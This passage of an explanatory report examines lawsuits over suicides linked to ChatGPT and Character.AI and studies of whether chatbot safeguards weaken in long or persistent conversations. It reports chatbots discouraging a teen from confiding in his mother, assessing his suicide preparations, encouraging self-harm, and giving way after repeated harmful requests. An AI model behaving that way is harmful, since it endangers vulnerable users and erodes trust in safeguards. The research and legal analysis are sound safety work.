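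- February 2024: Li, Liu and colleagues showed that a chatbot could drift from its instructions within eight rounds of dialogue.
- May 2024: ChatGPT's new voice mode prompted OpenAI's first study of how the chatbot affected its users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.
- October 2024: Garcia sued Character.AI over her son's death.
- March 2025: OpenAI's leaders received the emails about ChatGPT's uncanny understanding.
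- April 2025: OpenAI released its overly agreeable update on the 25th and withdrew it before the month ended.

Only the first two clearly came in time for Character.AI to protect Peralta and Setzer. The Belgian case was the death of one user of another company's app, and his widow's account could not establish the cause. But it showed that a companion chatbot could become part of a suicidal person's last weeks, which is reason enough to include a suicide hotline in a similar app.

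OpenAI had more warning. Li and colleagues' results had little to do with suicide, but they gave a reason to test long conversations. Garcia's suit, which became public almost six months before Adam's death, was a far more direct warning. It described a 14-year-old who had died after confiding in a chatbot for months. OpenAI could answer that it made a general assistant, not a romantic companion, but by the December before his death Adam was telling ChatGPT that the thought of suicide calmed him.

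The April withdrawal came after Adam's death but before Enneking's in August 2025 and Mathias Habib's in April 2026. It showed that OpenAI could pull a version from hundreds of millions of users within days when it judged the behavior bad enough.

### Knowing about a risk and knowing how to prevent it

The lawyers often argue that because a company knew its chatbot was dangerous, it knew how to stop the danger, but the second claim needs separate evidence. For example, a drug company that learns one of its pills sometimes disturbs the heartbeat may not know how to change the pill, but it can still print a warning, keep the pill from patients with weak hearts and monitor the people who take it.

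As soon as OpenAI knew that ChatGPT's safeguards became less reliable in long conversations, it could have warned parents, even without a way to fix the problem. The Raines sue separately over the failure to warn, and that claim depends on when OpenAI found out, not on whether anyone knew how to make the safeguards last. OpenAI did not give that date in its August 2025 post.

Restricting the product for teenagers required little more than knowing which users were teenagers. Age checks can fail, but according to the complaint, the product's memory already included Adam's age.

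Scale makes monitoring harder. OpenAI reported more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025, according to Bergman and Jain's brief. OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% implies that about a million of them show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. Reviewing each of those users for ten minutes would take 175,000 hours a week, or more than 4,000 full-time staff. The company could have started with a much smaller group, such as minors with repeated scores above 90%. The size of that group is an important missing number. The lawyers knew how Adam's story ended when they picked out his account, but a reviewer in March 2025 would have had to distinguish it from other accounts with similar scores, most of whose users would survive. OpenAI could count those accounts to show whether review was practical.

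The lawyers' inference is weakest on repairing the model. They allege that OpenAI's system had "every capability needed" to identify Adam as a high-risk user. But a classifier that could add up 377 flags is much simpler than a model that can reliably interpret them. In 2026 OpenAI described new training, developed with mental health experts, to help ChatGPT recognize warning signs that emerge over a conversation. The company would not have needed to improve that ability if it had been ready in 2025.

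For Adam, though, the simpler tool might have been enough to bring in a person. He had said plainly many times that he was suicidal, and the alleged scores suggest that the existing classifier detected this. OpenAI may not have known how to make GPT-4o answer him safely every time, but it knew how to send a worrying conversation to a human reviewer, because it was doing so for users who threatened other people.

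## The companies' defence in court and the rulings so far

On November 25, 2025, OpenAI answered the suit that Adam Raine's parents had brought in San Francisco. Its lawyers wrote that Adam's death, "while devastating, was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Insurance Journal. If that is correct, OpenAI owes his parents nothing for his death, even if it designed ChatGPT badly.

### The argument that Adam misused ChatGPT

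OpenAI's lawyers argue that Adam was in danger long before he used ChatGPT and that he got past its safeguards. They cite his own messages, in which he told ChatGPT that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. They say it directed him to crisis resources or people he trusted more than 100 times, and that in his last weeks he told it he had repeatedly reached out to such people and they had ignored him. They also argue that OpenAI's terms barred him from asking for advice about self-harm.

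A defender of OpenAI could also argue that a death that follows chats about suicide is weak evidence, on its own, that the chats caused it. OpenAI's estimate implies that about a million users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some of them will die whatever ChatGPT writes, and their families will then find chats about suicide on their devices. The Raines therefore need the content of ChatGPT's replies to make their case.

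Adam's parents quote him on his earlier suicidal thoughts in their own complaint. That history makes causation harder to prove, because nobody can observe what he would have done without ChatGPT. But it is a poor excuse for a failed safeguard, since safeguards against self-harm exist largely for people who already have such thoughts.

OpenAI's claim that people ignored Adam is weaker. It rests on what he told ChatGPT, which can't establish that anyone noticed a cry for help and disregarded it. The family can also answer it with the chats, in which ChatGPT called it wise not to open up to his mother and asked him not to leave in view something he wanted his family to find. OpenAI can't easily blame other people for his isolation if ChatGPT was advising him to keep things from them.

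In its filing, OpenAI attributes the harm to Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT", as quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". The chats partly support Edelson, because ChatGPT suggested the excuse of writing fiction before Adam used it, and Adam used no excuse on his last night.

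"Unforeseeable" is the hardest of those words to defend, because a company that forbids a use in its terms has foreseen it. OpenAI also published an example refusal to a question about suicide methods in May 2024, months before Adam first asked ChatGPT about homework.

OpenAI cited another term, under which users agree not to rely on ChatGPT's output "as a sole source of truth or factual information". That term is relevant to a user who acted on a false statement, but the Raines complain of encouragement and assistance, which could do harm even if every fact in the replies were correct.

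OpenAI also argues in the filing that Adam's misuse caused or contributed to the harm "in whole or in part". California juries can divide fault by percentage, so OpenAI could lose its main argument and still persuade a jury to reduce the damages.

### What more than 100 referrals can show

Both sides accept that ChatGPT often told Adam to seek help. But OpenAI's figure for how often it did so combines crisis resources with "trusted individuals", so a suggestion to talk to a friend counts the same as a hotline number. The figure also comes without dates, so it doesn't show when ChatGPT made these suggestions.

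Different patterns of failure could produce the same number of referrals. The family counts 213 mentions of suicide. If ChatGPT had given a referral in reply to half of them, at a steady rate from first to last, the total would be about 107, and the safeguard would have been mediocre throughout. The total would also be about 107 if ChatGPT had given a referral for 90% of the first 80 mentions and only 26% of the other 133, but then the safeguard would have eroded badly. A model that referred the teenager whenever he wrote plainly, and failed only when he disguised a request, could also reach that total.

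OpenAI's defense depends on something like that last version of events, but the published chats fit that version least well, because ChatGPT's final failure, on April 11, came after Adam had plainly said what he was preparing.

A member of OpenAI's safety team told The New York Times that the company had trained ChatGPT to keep talking when a user discussed suicide, while directing the user to helplines, because users found an abrupt ending jarring. eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* repeated this account. The count of referrals therefore measures how often ChatGPT followed one part of its training, and a reader would have to see the rest of each reply to judge whether it was safe.

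The sealed transcripts could settle much of this, and more of them may become public. OpenAI wrote in a December update to *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the Raines had chosen to keep only selected parts sealed, and that the company would follow the court's decision.

### The ruling in Garcia v. Character Technologies

The most detailed ruling so far came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia's suit over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer. Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, asked the court to dismiss the suit before anyone had gathered evidence. In an order signed on May 20, 2025, Judge Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims go ahead. The order made no findings about what the chatbot did to Setzer, because a judge deciding a request to dismiss assumes that the facts in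 the complaint are true and asks whether the law would then allow the claims.

The company made three main arguments in its motion: that the chatbot's output is protected speech, that product liability law does not apply to a service, and that the company had no legal duty to prevent the death. *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), a set of slides from George Mason University, quotes these arguments.

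The company had precedent for its free-speech defence. Courts have dismissed suits over music, films and video games, including suits over "speech that allegedly caused a minor to commit suicide", according to the motion as quoted by the think tank AEI. Conway agreed that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but she found that it relied on analogies to video games and social media without explaining why words strung together by a language model are speech. She drew on a Supreme Court opinion in which Justice Barrett asked whether a human makes an expressive choice when an AI tool does the choosing.

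The judge said she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. She did not rule that it isn't speech, and the company could have argued the point again later. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, called her analysis "cursory". The criticism has some force, because she identified the right question, whether the output is expressive, but mostly postponed answering it.

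**Product or service.** Under strict product liability, a company pays for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. Someone harmed by a service generally has to prove that the provider was careless. Products are typically physical objects such as cars and water heaters, and courts have usually refused to treat ideas and words as products.

Conway separated Garcia's objections to what the characters wrote about sex and suicide from her objections to the app's design. Garcia complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, lacked a way to report problems, gave characters human mannerisms and did not let users exclude indecent material. Conway ruled that Character.AI was a product "so far as" the claims arose from defects in the app, and not from ideas or expressions within it. She reasoned that the alleged design defects had made the harmful conversations possible.

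Safety training is hard to classify as either product design or expression. It is a design choice, but users encounter it only through the chatbot's words. If the training weakens after 200 turns and the chatbot then writes something dangerous, one lawyer could call that a defect and another could call it expression. A missing age check is plainly part of the app. Conway didn't have to choose how to classify safety training, because Garcia's complaint alleged enough defects of this simpler kind.

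In Florida, a defendant is not liable for another person's suicide unless it owed that person a legal duty. A hospital can owe this duty to a patient in its custody. Garcia conceded that the company never had physical custody of her son, and Conway found no legal authority for treating control over a chatbot as a substitute. But Conway accepted a broader argument for a duty, that by releasing the app the company had created a foreseeable risk it was in a position to control.

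Claims for failure to warn, deceptive practices and unjust enrichment also survived, as did a claim that the company had broken a Florida law against simulating sexual activity online for children. Google stayed in the case because Garcia had adequately alleged that it supplied part of the technology and knowingly assisted. Conway put off deciding whether her court had jurisdiction over the company's two founders. She dismissed only one claim outright, for intentionally inflicting emotional distress on Garcia herself, because the conduct was directed at Garcia's son and Garcia wasn't present.

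Conway refused to allow an early appeal in July 2025, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The January 2026 settlement ended the case ten months before its trial date. No appeals court reviewed her reasoning, and other courts are free to reject it. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, had warned that such early wins might give plaintiffs "false hope". The settlement doesn't confirm or refute that warning, since companies settle weak claims as well as strong ones.

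### Section 230, safer designs and causation

Conway's order contains no ruling on Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from suits over content that other people supply. Social media companies rely on it because their users write the posts, but it is harder for a chatbot company to use this defence because its own model writes the replies. Character.AI might have had a slightly stronger argument than OpenAI, because its users write the character descriptions and can edit what a character has written. But Garcia's case concerned replies that no user wrote, such as "please do, my sweet king".

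She also did not have to decide whether the company could practically have made a safer version, known as a "feasible alternative design". Design defect cases often depend on that question. In California, once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the harm, the maker may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

The technical explanation for the failures could become a legal defence. The National Law Review suggests that language models may not fit the usual analysis, because no programmer wrote the line that caused the harm. It quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in April 2025 that when such a system acts, "we have no idea, at a specific or precise level," why it makes its choices. A plaintiff who had to identify the faulty part of GPT-4o's training would struggle to do so. But an alternative design can also be a change outside the model, such as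 a crisis banner or a human reviewer, which does not require understanding the model's inner workings.

Causation is probably the hardest question for the families. They don't have to show that a chatbot was the only cause of a death, and California juries generally ask whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor. But courts have often been reluctant to find causation in suicide cases because they treat suicide as the person's own act. Conway assumed causation because Garcia had alleged it, so her ruling offers little guidance on how a jury would weigh a boy's earlier troubles against months of chats.

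Some families have tried to strengthen this part of their cases with criminal law. Four of the first eight suits allege that OpenAI broke a California statute against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, according to *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. Breaking a safety law can count as negligence in itself. But because the statute requires a deliberate act, the families would have to connect a chatbot reply that reads as encouragement to something that people at OpenAI intended.

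When a woman sued OpenAI in Florida over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, the company also argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument would be harder to make about Adam Raine, who repeatedly told ChatGPT that he meant to die, although OpenAI could still say that no employee had read his messages.

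### Thirty-three suits before one judge

In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy of the Superior Court of California grouped 12 suits against OpenAI into one proceeding, the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). Coordination lets a single judge handle the questions the suits share, but each plaintiff still has to prove what happened in their own case. OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines, who had sued before the others, opposed it. Murphy's order paused all the cases, including theirs, until a trial judge took over, and during the pause neither side could file motions over evidence or pursue challenges to the complaints.

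The suits vary. The Volokh Conspiracy noted that five of the eight in the original request concern deaths, and that the people who died were aged 16 to 48. Only Adam Raine and Amaurie Lacey were minors. A ruling that ChatGPT is a product would help every plaintiff relying on product liability, but a finding about causation in one death would do little to settle it in another.

OpenAI said in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published that month, that plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more cases. It asked the public to reserve judgment, saying that first filings often leave out important circumstances.

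By a hearing on July 24, there were about two dozen suits. Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that plaintiffs' lawyers told the court to expect 50 or more, in litigation that could last for years. The family of Mathias Habib sued in October. On December 1, The San Francisco Focal reported that 33 coordinated suits were before Judge Ethan Schulman.

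Whether ChatGPT is a product was still a central question. OpenAI calls it "a software-based service". California courts could rule either way. In 2023, one dismissed a design claim against Meta because it considered Facebook more like a service, while a federal court in the state instead examined the features of social media platforms one by one. No ruling by Schulman on the question appears to be public, nor does a trial date or a full list of pending motions.

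On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight states, from Arizona to West Virginia, announced separate suits against OpenAI, outside this proceeding. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages. Many of their claims resemble ones that states had recently settled with Meta. A state enforcing consumer protection law may not have to prove that a product caused a particular death. If these suits rest on such laws, the causation defense that OpenAI uses against the Raines would help it much less.

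As of early December 2026, no court had decided whether ChatGPT's safeguards weaken in long conversations, or whether they did in Adam Raine's. A trial might not settle either question. A jury could find the product defective because nobody reviewed the conversations of a suicidal 16-year-old, or find for OpenAI because it doubted that ChatGPT caused his death. It could reach either verdict without deciding whether the safeguards weakened as the conversations grew longer.

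## Do safeguards weaken as a conversation grows longer?

Suppose each of a chatbot's replies has a 0.1% chance of being unsafe. Over 300 replies, the chance of at least one unsafe reply is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%, even though the safeguards have not weakened.

If the chance of an unsafe reply instead climbs steadily from 0.1% at the first reply to 1% at the last, the chance of at least one unsafe reply is about 81%. Only this second chatbot's safeguards weaken as the conversation grows longer.

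You can't tell from the total alone whether a chatbot's safeguards eroded, because a chatbot that fails at a constant rate of 0.55% also has an 81% chance of at least one unsafe reply over 300 replies. The timing of the failures is more informative. The constant-rate chatbot would average 0.55 unsafe replies in its first hundred and 0.55 in its last, while the eroding chatbot would average 0.25 in its first hundred and 0.85 in its last. The dates and turn numbers missing from the families' excerpts would therefore help show whether the safeguards weakened.

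Scores for whole conversations are hard to interpret for a similar reason. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 98.6% on single high-risk messages and 86% on longer scenarios. If one poor reply were enough to fail a scenario, a model that handled every high-risk message with the same 98.6% reliability would pass only about 86% of scenarios containing eleven of them. Anthropic's actual grading is more complicated, but a gap of that size could appear even if safeguards didn't weaken during the conversation.

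### What a test has to hold fixed

To test whether safeguards weaken during a conversation, a tester must send the same message early and late, use the same model version, and grade the replies by the same standard. The tester must also repeat the test many times, because a model can answer the same message differently each time.

A thorough test would send the same message after earlier conversations that differ in subject as well as length. A month of algebra homework and a month of talk about wanting to die can fill the same number of messages. If only the talk about wanting to die made the replies worse, a cap on the number of messages would be a poor remedy, because it would stop the homework too.

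### What chatbots wrote in real long-running chats

The largest published analysis of such chats, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), concerns people who became delusional. It covers the logs of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm that they or their families linked to a chatbot. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the average was about 82, so a small number of very long conversations account for much of the total. Only four participants gave their ages, which ranged from 30 to 55.

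The researchers defined 28 kinds of message and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash label the whole collection. When they checked a sample of 560 messages by hand, the model's labels matched the human majority 77.9% of the time. Two of the researchers also read all 81 messages that the model had flagged as suicidal and kept 69.

After these messages, the chatbot acknowledged the person's feelings in 66.2% of cases, discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%, and encouraged self-harm or made it easier in 9.9%. One of the 19 participants died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

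Moore and colleagues' main results don't show whether replies to suicidal messages got worse as conversations grew longer. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation lasted more than twice as long on average. After the chatbot implied that it was sentient, the rest lasted more than 50% longer. The researchers suggest that safeguards against such messages may weaken over many turns, or that the messages may keep people talking. Their calculation measures how much conversation followed a message, not how much came before it, so it fits the second explanation better.

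Even if safeguards don't weaken during a conversation, each mention of suicide is another chance for a harmful reply. At the 9.9% rate, a person who mentioned suicide ten times would have about a 65% chance of receiving at least one reply that encouraged or facilitated self-harm. The rate for ordinary users is probably lower, because these participants came forward after something had gone badly wrong.

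### The same messages with more conversation behind them

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, used these logs for the closest published test of whether safeguards weaken as a conversation grows longer. It replayed 589 stretches of up to 20 messages, drawn from 18 participants' chats, to models from five companies. At each user message, the model read the real conversation up to that point and wrote its own reply. The researchers scored and discarded that reply, then continued with the original transcript. Every model therefore saw the same user messages, and a model's own bad reply could not affect its later ones.

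To test the effect of length, the team gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the same stretches of conversation with more of the preceding messages included. The model failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time with no extra messages and 41.1% of the time with 350 extra messages, or about 175 turns. Because the users' messages were no graver in the longer version, this is better evidence that safeguards weaken as a conversation grows longer than a comparison of early and late replies in an ordinary chat.

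The drop may partly come from imitation, since a model that reads many replies without a warning may produce another. The team adjusted for how often the chatbot's earlier replies had shown the behavior being measured. After that adjustment, GPT-5.4 still discouraged harm to the user or others about 4 percentage points less often with each additional 100 messages.

The safeguard against actively helping did not clearly weaken. GPT-5.4 never facilitated self-harm in the short replays, and extra conversation had no effect distinguishable from zero on facilitating harm to oneself or others. It had no clear effect on sycophancy either. A long conversation therefore seems to have weakened this model's tendency to urge people toward safety more than its refusal to help them hurt themselves. Both kinds of failure appear in Adam Raine's chats. ChatGPT advised him against confiding in his mother,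 and two weeks later it assessed his preparations. The replays offer some evidence that erosion explains the first failure, but little that it explains the second.

The self-harm sample is small, with 40 stretches from six people. The 30.0% comes from all 40 stretches, while the 41.1% comes only from those with 350 earlier messages available, so some of the increase could reflect which conversations remained. The researchers published checks that used the same set of conversations throughout for delusional replies and replies about violence, but not for self-harm. They also did not test adding 350 harmless messages, so the result can't separate the effect of the conversations' length from that of their disturbing content.

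The model mattered more than the extra messages. GPT-5.4 did much better with 350 additional messages in its context than GPT-4o did in the short replays, where GPT-4o failed to discourage self-harm in 70.0% of its replies. Newer and larger models did not always do better. Claude Haiku 4.5 discouraged self-harm in 52.3% of its replies, compared with 47.4% for the larger Claude Opus 4.7 and 28.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These percentages cover every reply in a stretch, and some of the user messages may not have called for a warning.

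The replays also provide weak evidence about GPT-4o, the model Adam used. In the original chats, which could have had long histories, 28.0% of the replies in these stretches discouraged self-harm. When GPT-4o answered the same messages with at most 20 messages of context, 30.0% did, so shortening the history barely helped. However, the team had picked these stretches because the original chatbot discouraged self-harm at least once in them. This makes the original replies look better than usual and could hide a benefit from the shorter context.

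### A user who keeps pressing

The decline is much steeper when the user keeps asking for something harmful. Salmani and Lewis ran 2,500 of their 51-reply conversations, and the trees of shorter ones, for each of two harmful requests and three models that anyone can download: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B.

On average across the models and requests, 96% of first replies were safe. This fell to 49% by the sixth reply and about 30% by the 51st. The lowest result was Gemma's on the medical request, where 15% of the final replies were safe.

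The failure rate for each reply went up, so this pattern can't be explained by longer conversations having more replies that could fail. But about seven-tenths of the total decline had happened by the sixth reply, which looks more like a response to being asked again than an effect of the number of messages. If the number of messages were wearing the safeguards down, the decline should have been spread more evenly over the conversation. A repeated request differs from the first, even in the same words, because it shows that the user was not satisfied with the model's refusal.

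Salmani and Lewis do not attribute their results to the number of turns alone. They also note that the increasingly hostile conversation around each reply may have influenced how their classifier, Meta's Llama Guard 4, labeled that reply. They did not check the labels against human judgments.

Their experiment is fairly similar to Adam Raine's March 21 exchange, in which ChatGPT's refusal lasted only until his next message. It is much less relevant to Juliana Peralta, who was confiding in her chatbot rather than pressing it for something it had refused.

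### Models that responded better later on

In some long tests, safeguards have grown stronger as the conversation went on. In late 2025, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026, *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*) sent the same 30 messages, one a day, to 15 models. The messages were written as if from a fictional man, stressed, isolated and short of sleep, who gradually moved from odd experiences into psychosis. Four psychology students rated each reply on a four-step scale, which ran from going along with the man's ideas to consistently treating them as possible signs of illness.

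Eleven of the 15 models raised the possibility of illness. The three Claude 4.5 models began doing so between day 3 and day 6, and stayed at the top of the scale for 21 to 26 of the 30 days. GPT-4o first did so on day 22 and did so consistently from day 25. Claude Opus 4.1 changed abruptly on day 21. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, never raised the possibility.

Most of these models did best in the last week or held steady once they had recognized the danger, whereas a model whose safeguards simply wore away would have done best in the first week. But the man's condition also became more obvious as the month went on, which could have hidden some weakening. An adversarial test has the opposite problem, because a more determined user can make a model's safeguards look weaker than they are.

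Claude Opus 3 and DeepSeek-V3 behaved like the chatbot in OpenAI's hotline example. Each suggested professional help once, on day 3, and never again as the man got worse. Each model had only one conversation, so either result could be chance. Still, a family would fear this pattern, in which a good early reply created trust and weeks passed without another.

Models that detected the danger also did not always respond protectively. Both versions of GPT-5.1 came to treat the messages as signs of illness, but neither ever advised the man to take a break from the chatbot. The Claude 4.5 models gave that advice on 23 to 28 days. The four models that missed the illness offered more emotional support as he declined, which someone in his position might have seen as growing kindness.

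*“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) varied the length of the history more directly. According to 404 Media, it compared replies to a user's first message with replies 50 turns into the conversation and after all 116 turns. The user believed that the visible world was a computer simulation. GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini gave the riskiest replies, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 gave safer ones. Sterna and colleagues describe the result as evidence that models respond differently to accumulated context. If so, a single average across chatbots would hide the most useful finding, that some models handle a long history much better than others.

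Both studies concern delusions, and a model could handle those well and still fail a suicidal user. But they suggest that chatbot safeguards don't inevitably weaken as a conversation grows longer.

### The user's distress and the chatbot's role

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) kept conversation length constant and varied the severity of the user's suicidal thoughts. The study held 960 conversations of 20 turns each with chatbots that the public was using in 2026. A language model played six invented people, from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow. The person had passive thoughts of suicide in half of the conversations and an explicit plan in the other half. GPT-5.4 marked each chatbot reply for nine kinds of harmful behavior, such as validating a harmful belief or taking the place of professional care. A reply could receive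 several marks.

The table gives the approximate number of harmful marks per conversation.

| Chatbot | Passive thoughts of suicide | Explicit plan |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 15 | 20 |
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 12 | 18 |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 11 | 21 |
| Replika, a companion app | 6 | 18 |
| Grok 4.3 | 9 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 1 |
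| Claude Sonnet 5 | under 2 | under 2 |

Length can't explain these differences, since every conversation had 20 turns. If a teenager's messages moved from vague suicidal thoughts to a plan over three months, Replika's replies would seem to get worse and GPT-5.5's would seem to improve. A parent reading the Replika replies afterward might conclude that the safeguards had weakened, but in both cases the cause could be the change in the teenager's messages.

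The character's role affected the kind of harm more than the amount. The three Character.AI characters ran on the same default model, and at least 85% of each character's conversations contained five or more harmful marks. When the user had passive thoughts of suicide, the bully shamed them more than four times per conversation, while the friend almost never did. Once the user had a plan, the friend was more likely than the bully to encourage it. Grok, a general chatbot rather than a companion, also produced five or more harmful marks in 82.5% of its conversations. Liao and colleagues could not tell whether the models' training, their standing instructions or some other part of the products caused these results.

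The companion apps also rarely made crisis referrals. They made one in 5.4% of conversations about passive thoughts of suicide, compared with 82.9% for the general chatbots. When the user had a plan, the figures were 17.9% and 96.7%. A rate as low as 5.4% can't fall much further as a conversation grows longer. Juliana Peralta's parents similarly say that Hero never gave her a crisis resource, although she was using an older version of Character.AI.

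Two of the invented users were teenagers. The 13-year-old girl received an average of 9.5 harmful marks from the companion apps when she had passive thoughts of suicide and 16.0 when she had a plan. For the 17-year-old boy, the averages were 11.6 and 18.3. The general chatbots averaged 6.2 for the girl in both situations, and went from 3.0 to 5.1 for the boy. When the widow had a plan, she received 29.2 marks from the companion apps, more than either teenager, though her story differed from theirs in much more than age.

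In one set of conversations, the girl opened by telling each of the four general chatbots that everyone would be better off without her. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 asked about thoughts of self-harm or suicide in their first replies. About halfway through its conversation, Gemini told her that wanting to disappear was "a desire for peace" and didn't offer a crisis resource. One failure at that point doesn't show that the risk was rising, since it could have been constant. Liao and colleagues would have to compare failure rates at early and late turns to find out whether failures became more common, but their main results compare rates by the user's stage of crisis. The tests in which Garcia's side and Harrison Dupré posed as teenagers were too short and too few to show a trend either.

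GPT-5.4's grading of the 960 conversations warrants some caution. Six experts approved the definitions of harmful behavior but did not check the model's marks. It may have detected harm more readily when the user's messages were explicit, which would exaggerate the difference between the two stages. It also graded a chatbot from its own developer, although Anthropic's Claude received the fewest marks for harmful behavior.

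### How far the tests are from the deaths

In the longest self-harm replay, GPT-5.4 had fewer than 400 earlier messages that the team could use for its headline comparison. Adam Raine and ChatGPT eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day, by his family's count. Extending the measured decline of 4 points per 100 messages to his months of use would be a mistake, because the rate can't keep falling at a constant pace and the model may not have had all his messages in its context. The tests don't show whether the decline levels off after a few hundred messages or becomes much worse.

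They also leave out features of the products he and the others used. The replays had no memory feature, so they could not show what happens when a chatbot remembers a user's despair from earlier conversations. *DelusionEval* found GPT-4o less harmful in the replays than in the original chats. The researchers expected some of this difference because they had deliberately selected harmful conversations, but they suggest that memory or standing instructions in the real product may also have contributed. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares models accessed through developer software with the chat apps people normally use, and warns that testers almost never use the apps. Liao and colleagues did test the apps, but only in short conversations.

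None of the published tests cited here covers Character.AI's 2023 model. The short replays and the 30-day script included GPT-4o, but the experiment that added hundreds of messages used only GPT-5.4. The measured effect of conversation length therefore comes from a newer model than the children used, responding to other people's conversations.

The evidence still supports only a limited answer. Longer conversations seem to have made at least one recent model less likely to steer a suicidal user toward safety, but this effect was smaller than the difference between that model and GPT-4o. Other models improved or held steady as a user's condition became clearer. When a user repeatedly demanded harmful help, replies got worse within a few turns. On the companion apps, referrals were rare from the start of the conversation.

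A chatbot with a constant failure rate could also appear to get worse during a crisis, because the user sends more risky messages. The Raines allege that OpenAI's classifier flagged two or three of Adam's messages a week in December and more than 20 a week by April. If ChatGPT had answered one in ten flagged messages dangerously throughout, it would have given about one dangerous reply a month in December and about two a week by April.

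That calculation is an illustration, and its 10% rate comes from people whose chats had already gone wrong. It also doesn't explain why ChatGPT at first withheld an answer about a method on March 21 but answered a plain question on April 11. With the full transcripts, a researcher could divide the number of dangerous replies by the number of comparable messages in each month and see whether the rate had risen.

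## Would measures already known have stopped these conversations?

Even if a company cannot make its model answer safely 300 turns into a conversation, it can use separate software to hide a reply, show a hotline number, stop the chat or alert an adult. Some of this technology was already old when the children began writing to chatbots. Search engines had offered crisis numbers for over a decade, as Saltz and Leibowicz point out, but Character.AI had no crisis banner until around October 2024.

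Except for age and time limits, these measures usually depend on software that detects when a user is in danger, and that software makes mistakes. The more harm a false alarm would do, the surer the company has to be before it acts.

### Blocking a reply or switching to a safer model

When a moderation classifier scores a message or reply above a threshold, the software can withhold the reply or switch the conversation to a different model. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it was moving sensitive conversations to safer models.

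Companies could already block replies in 2024. When Garcia's side tested Character.AI that August, its filter was interrupting sexual messages. Switching a conversation to another model is harder because it requires a second model that responds better. Character.AI did not introduce its separate model for teenagers until that December, and GPT-4o was new that year.

The best evidence for switching models comes from the *DelusionEval* replays, in which GPT-4o failed to discourage self-harm more than twice as often as GPT-5.4. The newer model did better even though it was given conversations in which another chatbot had often replied badly, as a replacement model would be. But GPT-5.4 didn't exist when Adam Raine was alive, so the result is weak evidence about whether switching could have helped him.

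Blocking works best against content that looks dangerous on its own, such as instructions. It could have stopped ChatGPT's answers about methods on March 21 and April 11, even after the model had written them. It would probably have let through the advice not to confide in his mother.

A threshold low enough to catch more dangerous content also blocks people who are looking for help. Saltz and Leibowicz describe research by the think tank RAND in which Gemini would not say how many people in the United States die by suicide each year. ChatGPT declined to name the best online resources for someone having suicidal thoughts, even though crisis referrals are meant to encourage people to seek such resources.

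### How many alarms would be false

At OpenAI's estimate of 0.15%, one million weekly users would include 1,500 who show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

- 0.90 × 1,500 = 1,350 people flagged correctly
- 0.01 × 998,500 = 9,985 people flagged by mistake

Only 12% of these alarms are real, although the classifier is right about 99% of users.

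Scoring single messages makes the problem worse, because dangerous messages are rarer than users in danger. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. With the same error rates, a classifier run on a million messages would catch 450 of the 500 with such signs and wrongly flag 9,995 others, so only about 4% of its flags would be correct.

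Even a correct flag doesn't mean that the person will die by suicide. Robert Litman's rule of thumb is that three or four of every hundred people at high risk will do so within a couple of years. If that held for the 1,350 people whom the classifier flagged correctly, 40 to 54 of them would die, or one for every 210 to 280 of the 11,335 flagged accounts. The rule may not fit ChatGPT users, but it shows why a company can't wait to act until it knows who will die.

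Clinicians have the same difficulty. They use structured tools such as the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale to describe the severity of a person's risk in common terms. Yet Saltz and Leibowicz report that some in the field question how appropriate risk assessment is. A person labeled low-risk may soon act on thoughts they never mentioned, and someone labeled high-risk may no longer be in acute distress. Risk can also rise and fall within a single conversation, so last week's score may be out of date.

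#### Repeated flags on one account

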